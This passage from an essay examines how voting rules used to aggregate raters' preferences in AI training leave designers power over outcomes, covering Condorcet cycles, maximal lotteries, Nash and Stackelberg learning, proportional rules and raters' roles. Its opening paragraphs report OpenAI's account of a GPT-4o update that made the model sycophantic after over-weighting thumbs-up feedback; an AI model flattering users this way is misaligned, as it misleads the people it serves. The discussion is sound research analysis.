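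OpenAI's account is an early assessment, not a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The account is good evidence that changing the balance of rewards can alter a model's behaviour in ways that developers neither intend nor notice, but it does not show how much of the change in behaviour came from the thumbs-up signal.

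OpenAI had also received conflicting judgments before the release. Its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company followed the users and released the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. Users still supply the judgments under that plan, but OpenAI decides what counts as long-term satisfaction and how much weight it gets.

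## Whether a better voting rule limits the designers' power

Several researchers have proposed other aggregation rules for training AI systems. Under some of these rules, the designers no longer control certain choices, such as the candidate mix.

An example from Conitzer and colleagues helps to compare them. Twenty-three voters, whom we can treat as raters, rank three answers:

- Four rank them A, B, C.
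- Four rank them A, C, B.
- Nine rank them B, C, A.
- Four rank them C, A, B.
- Two rank them C, B, A.

A beats B 12 to 11, B beats C 13 to 10, and C beats A 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. The Borda count elects C, and so would the usual reward model with an even candidate mix. An instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and then elects A. Ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest majority, elects B. A designer who is free to pick the rule can therefore get any of the three answers.

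### A lottery instead of a winner

In one game, two players each pick an answer without seeing the other's choice, and a randomly chosen rater says which answer is better. A player who always picks A will usually lose to an opponent who picks C, so each player does best to choose at random among several answers. Social choice theorists call the best mixture in this game a "maximal lottery". No answer beats this mixture more than half the time. If there is a Condorcet winner, the mixture consists of that answer alone.

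Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, trains a language model towards this mixture. It replaces the reward model, which gives each response one score, with a preference model that predicts how raters would choose between any two responses and can therefore represent a cycle.

In the symmetric three-voter cycle, the trained model gives each answer a third of the time. In an uneven cycle, Pásztor and colleagues show that each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. Among the 23 raters, the margin is 1 between A and B, 3 between B and C, and 7 between A and C, so the model gives A 3 times in 11, B 7 times and C once.

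The maximal lottery removes one of the designers' powers, because once the preference model is accurate for every pair, it no longer matters how often raters saw each pair. In the earlier example of frank, measured and evasive answers, it always gives the frank answer, which is the Condorcet winner, however many evasive answers are included. But if nobody has compared A with C, the preference model's prediction for that pair is a guess, and Pásztor and colleagues acknowledge that such methods depend on a representative preference model.

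The drawback is that people who ask the same question get different answers at random. Chance replaces the designer's arbitrary choice, and most raters would still have preferred some other answer to the one that came up. The lottery's probabilities can also look odd. In Mackie's lopsided cycle, where 98 of the 99 voters prefer Z to X, the maximal lottery elects Y 97 times in 99, whereas supporters of the Borda count would choose Z.

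### How badly a rule can serve the average rater

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare training methods by how much raters value the results on average. They assume that each rater values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses by a personal Bradley–Terry model. A number s measures how strongly a rater's choice depends on the difference in value. When s is 5, a rater who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3 per cent of the time.

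A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average value to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect. The bounds below assume unlimited data.

| Method | Free to choose any response | Must stay close to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about s/2 | about s/2 |
| Usual reward model | at least about s when s is large, at most about s²/4 | can grow exponentially with s, or without limit |

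No method can guarantee a better figure than Nash learning does if each rater makes only one comparison. Suppose s is 5 and about 20 per cent of raters value response A at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A, but the majority cares so little that it chooses against A only 62 per cent of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. The average rater values A at 0.20 and every other response at 0.08, but no method can tell A apart from the rest using the comparisons alone.

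The exponential result for the usual reward model depends on which pairs the designers choose. Suppose raters almost always compare either A or B with a third response, C, which the base model hardly ever gives. Most raters like C best and slightly prefer A to B, but a tiny minority loves B. Those few raters can make B beat C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher score than A. Training cannot make C common because of the penalty for departing from the base model, so it promotes B, which most raters value least.

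Gölz and colleagues do not know whether the usual method can do as badly as this when the candidate mix matches the base model. Nash learning's bound holds for any mix in which every pair of responses has some chance of appearing. But it compares the result only with other mixtures of the listed responses, so it does not protect against a designer who keeps a good response off the list.

### A first answer and a revision

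Pásztor and colleagues object that random answers are undesirable where people need consistency. In their alternative, Stackelberg learning, a model gives a first answer and then revises it. Training rewards the revision for beating the first answer, and the first answer for being hard to beat.

With the 23 raters, the model first answers B, because B has the narrowest defeat. 11 raters prefer B to A, which beats it, while only 10 prefer C to B and 8 prefer A to C. If the user keeps asking for revisions, the model gives A, then C, then B again, and repeats the cycle in that order.

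This helps a user who wants one particular answer. In the symmetric case, a user who draws repeatedly from the maximal lottery gets that answer within three tries 70 per cent of the time. With successive revisions, three tries are always enough.

In tests on a small language model, a preference model favoured the revised answers over the first ones in 60.5 per cent of comparisons, but this is weak evidence about what people would prefer. When Pásztor and colleagues trained a larger model, its revisions followed checkable instructions for 62 per cent of prompts, compared with 67 per cent before training and 72 per cent for its first answers.

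Letting users ask for a revised answer gives them some of the power that the losers of a vote have when they can make a new proposal. But designers still decide whether to offer revisions, and anyone who doesn't ask for one sees only the first answer. Revisions also don't help when one decision has to apply to everyone, as when a system decides who receives a donated kidney.

### Proportional answers

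Maximal lotteries can also give a narrow majority complete control. If 51 per cent of raters prefer one of two answers, the model always gives that one. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two conditions to prevent this. The model must give each answer roughly in proportion to the share of raters who rank it first, and a group that misreports its rankings must not be able to make the model give its favourite answer more often than a limit that rises with the group's size. The Borda count and maximal lotteries fail both conditions.

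Picking a rater at random and giving their favourite answer satisfies both conditions perfectly, but developers usually have only comparisons between pairs of answers, which don't show each rater's favourite. Suppose two of the raters who rank the answers A, B, C switched to B, A, C, and the two who rank them C, B, A switched to C, A, B. Every head-to-head total would stay the same, but A would have six first places instead of eight, and B eleven instead of nine. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares of first places are consistent with the comparisons and train the model towards them.

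Their rule considers only first choices, so a compromise that everyone ranks second isn't guaranteed any share. The rule can also conflict with choosing the Condorcet winner. They provide an adjustable setting for balancing the two aims, but designers must then choose its value. Proportional answers would be a mistake for factual questions. If a tenth of raters believe a wrong dosage is right, the model should not recommend it a tenth of the time.

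### Rules that reward honest answers

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) look for rules under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. They assume that each person judges an option by a weighted sum of its features. Since they also allow outcomes that depend on chance, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply.

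One proposed solution holds a separate vote on each question the system will face, counting which side people take but not how strongly they feel, so nobody can gain by exaggerating. Following one randomly chosen person on each question also works, and a single trained model can match or closely approach the average effects of this random choice without storing a separate model for each person.

Ordinary training has the same average effects as asking a random rater each time, if raters compare the same questions, in the same proportions, as the system later receives. Designers control whether that condition holds. Wojtowicz and colleagues also cite work showing that raters can manipulate standard methods in a less restricted setting.

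Ignoring how strongly people feel can reduce total welfare. If one person would lose 1,000 units of welfare and 99 others would gain one unit each, following a randomly chosen person's preference imposes the loss 99 times in 100. In theory, there is no limit to how far the result can fall short of the best outcome. Such extreme cases did not arise in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI responses. But with the AI responses, both this method and ordinary training left some of the 2,387 raters worse off than random choices would have.

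Designers can rule this out by setting a minimum level of welfare for everyone, which in effect gives extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. They can instead limit the welfare loss that anyone's participation may impose on others, which reduces the weight of whoever imposes it. Both rules are easy to defend, but the first increases the influence of people with unusual preferences and the second can reduce it. In the data, accommodating the few people who needed the minimum considerably lowered everyone else's welfare, so the choice between the two rules matters most for those few.

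Rules that reward honesty protect raters from one another's dishonesty, but the planner still announces in advance how likely each person is to be chosen. Riker worried as much about whoever sets the agenda as about dishonest voters.

### What designers can still choose

The example of the 23 raters shows how far each rule limits a designer who withholds one answer. The table applies to training that follows the rule exactly, with no penalty for departing from the base model.

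| Rule | All three answers | Without A | Without B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward model | C | B | C | A |
| Maximal lottery | A 27%, B 64%, C 9% | B | C | A |
| Random rater's favourite | A 35%, B 39%, C 26% | B 57%, C 43% | A 35%, C 65% | A 52%, B 48% |

Under the maximal lottery, a designer who wants answer A can raise its share from 27 to 100 per cent by leaving out answer C. When the model follows a random rater, the same omission raises A's share only from 35 to 52 per cent. Proportional rules therefore reduce what designers gain by withholding answers, but don't stop them from doing it.

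The same is true of the choice of raters. If a recruiter replaces one person who ranks the answers A > B > C with one who ranks them B > A > C, then B becomes the Condorcet winner and the maximal lottery always picks it. Under the proportional rule, B gains about 4 percentage points.

Designers also choose the prompts, and a model has to apply what it learns from them to new ones. Halpern and colleagues add that a reward model can meet a social choice condition even when the language model trained on it does not. So a guarantee about rankings of answers to one prompt may not hold for the answers users see.

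### The case for choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers who train models on people's judgments already face collective decisions and would do better to make them deliberately, using social choice theory. They expect this to treat people more fairly, give more accurate answers to factual questions and win wider acceptance. They warn that ad hoc methods may marginalise groups and create conflict between them.

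Some of their suggestions go beyond the voting rule. Raters could write the answer they would prefer instead of choosing from a list, which would be like letting committee members make proposals. A system could also combine several answers in one response, so that users see more than one view. People affected by a system could delegate their say to someone they trust. Each of these would weaken the designers' control over the options or the raters, although designers would still have to turn what people wrote into training data.

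Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, worries that designers could manipulate AI systems that rely on society's aggregate values. Designers decide who counts, how to find out what those people value, and how to combine the results. They could count only their allies, ask loaded questions, or weight groups to favor their own side, as politicians do when they gerrymander electoral districts. But they don't need such crude methods. Several options are usually defensible, so a designer can work out which one leads to the desired result and give respectable reasons for choosing it.

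With the 23 raters, a designer who wants B can choose ranked pairs and truthfully say that it overrides the smallest majority, while one who wants C can choose the Borda count and truthfully say that it uses everyone's full ranking. Baum argues that designers cannot settle such questions by appealing to society's values, because nobody knows what those are until someone has chosen a way to combine individuals' values. Baum compares a biased system of this kind to the sham elections that authoritarian rulers hold to look legitimate.

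The argument relies on comparisons with politics, not on known cases of manipulated AI systems, so it shows that designers have the opportunity to manipulate but not how often they do. Baum also accepts that not all influence over collective values is bad, since campaigning for women's suffrage was a way of changing who counted. Telling good influence from bad therefore takes an ethical standard that doesn't come from the vote itself.

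### Whether raters are voters

A company that pays people to compare answers may not regard them as voters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have.

- Extension: raters apply the designers' own judgment to more cases than the designers have time for.
- Evidence: raters help designers find something out, either a fact or what a community thinks.
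- Authority: raters have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the people it affects.

OpenAI's researchers described their method for training InstructGPT in terms that fit extension. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and they screened prospective raters by how often the raters agreed with them. If raters' majorities cycle under extension, the raters may have misunderstood the instructions, or the designers' own criteria may conflict. Riker's complaint doesn't apply, because nobody has claimed to express a popular will. The remaining question is whether the designers should have this much power.

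When raters supply evidence about a fact, a cycle means that some of them are wrong. A poor choice of pairs may then produce a mistaken answer, but others can check it, so Riker's worry about arbitrary outcomes becomes a worry about accuracy. When raters supply evidence about a community's opinions, they are like poll respondents. Pollsters can honestly report that opinion is divided, or even that it cycles, without naming a winner. The risks are a biased sample and leading questions. Coyne therefore thinks majority labels can suit facts but recommends keeping the split votes when the aim is to measure opinion.

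Riker's complaint applies fully only when designers say that the raters decided. Coyne thinks raters can have the authority to decide if they are a random or representative group and the designers agree to be bound by their decisions, which would make them a kind of "mini-legislature". Conflicts such as whether a system should take a position on a political controversy seem to need such a group. But if the same group can choose A, B or C depending on the voting rule, the designers who chose the rule made part of the decision.

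In reply to a similar objection, Coyne says that designers can set up a process and then stay out of it, as governments do when they create independent agencies. This answers the worry that designers will overrule raters they disagree with, but it doesn't answer Riker, because an agenda setter may have done everything needed to steer the result before the first vote. Levine and Plott steered their flying club with an agenda they had written in advance. Staying out would protect raters only if someone other than the designers chose the options and the rule, or if the designers chose them without knowing whom those choices would favour.

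A company can also claim to follow one model while following another. If it says representative raters decided but screens them for agreement with its staff, the raters seem to take on some of the blame for harmful answers, even though the company kept control. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting a term from other philosophers.

To avoid confusion between the roles, Coyne recommends separate training processes for different kinds of question. Designers could set the system's tone themselves, consult experts about dosages, measure community opinion about offensive language, and leave political controversies to a representative group. Somebody would then have to decide how much each process counts when they conflict, a problem Coyne acknowledges is unresolved. OpenAI faced the same decision when it balanced user ratings against its other reward signals.

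### Riker's test applied to designers

Riker valued elections because they let citizens remove officials, whatever else the results meant. None of the researchers above applies that standard to AI designers, but it seems to me a better test of the designers' power than whether they use the right voting rule. Under it, the people a system affects should be able to see how its designers combined raters' judgments, and should have some way to remove whoever made those choices.

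To see the procedure, outsiders would need to know at least who the raters were, which responses they compared and how often, what happened to ties and split votes, and how much each reward model counted. They could then recompute the ranking under other rules. If several quite different rules agreed, as they do on Stephen Douglas in 1860, the designers' choice of rule would matter little. For the 23 raters, outsiders would find that the choice of rule determined the outcome. The published accounts from Meta and OpenAI show that companies can reveal some of these choices, but OpenAI explained its reward signals only after an update had gone wrong.

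Removing the designers is harder. Customers can switch to another company, which may deter a designer as the threat of defeat deters an official. But switching does little for a patient whose hospital uses the system to allocate kidneys, or for anyone when the alternatives are alike. Zhang and colleagues found that 21 leading models leaned towards the same values in English, which resembles Ingham's "class rule", where voters can dismiss any official but every successor holds the same views. In such cases a regulator, a court or an elected body with power over the designers would have to remove them, and citizens would need to be able to remove those officials in turn.

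By this test, a company that openly trains a system on its own preferences may do better than one that claims a mandate from its raters. Users of the first company's system know whom to blame, while the second company can answer every complaint by pointing to a vote, even though it chose the options the raters voted on.
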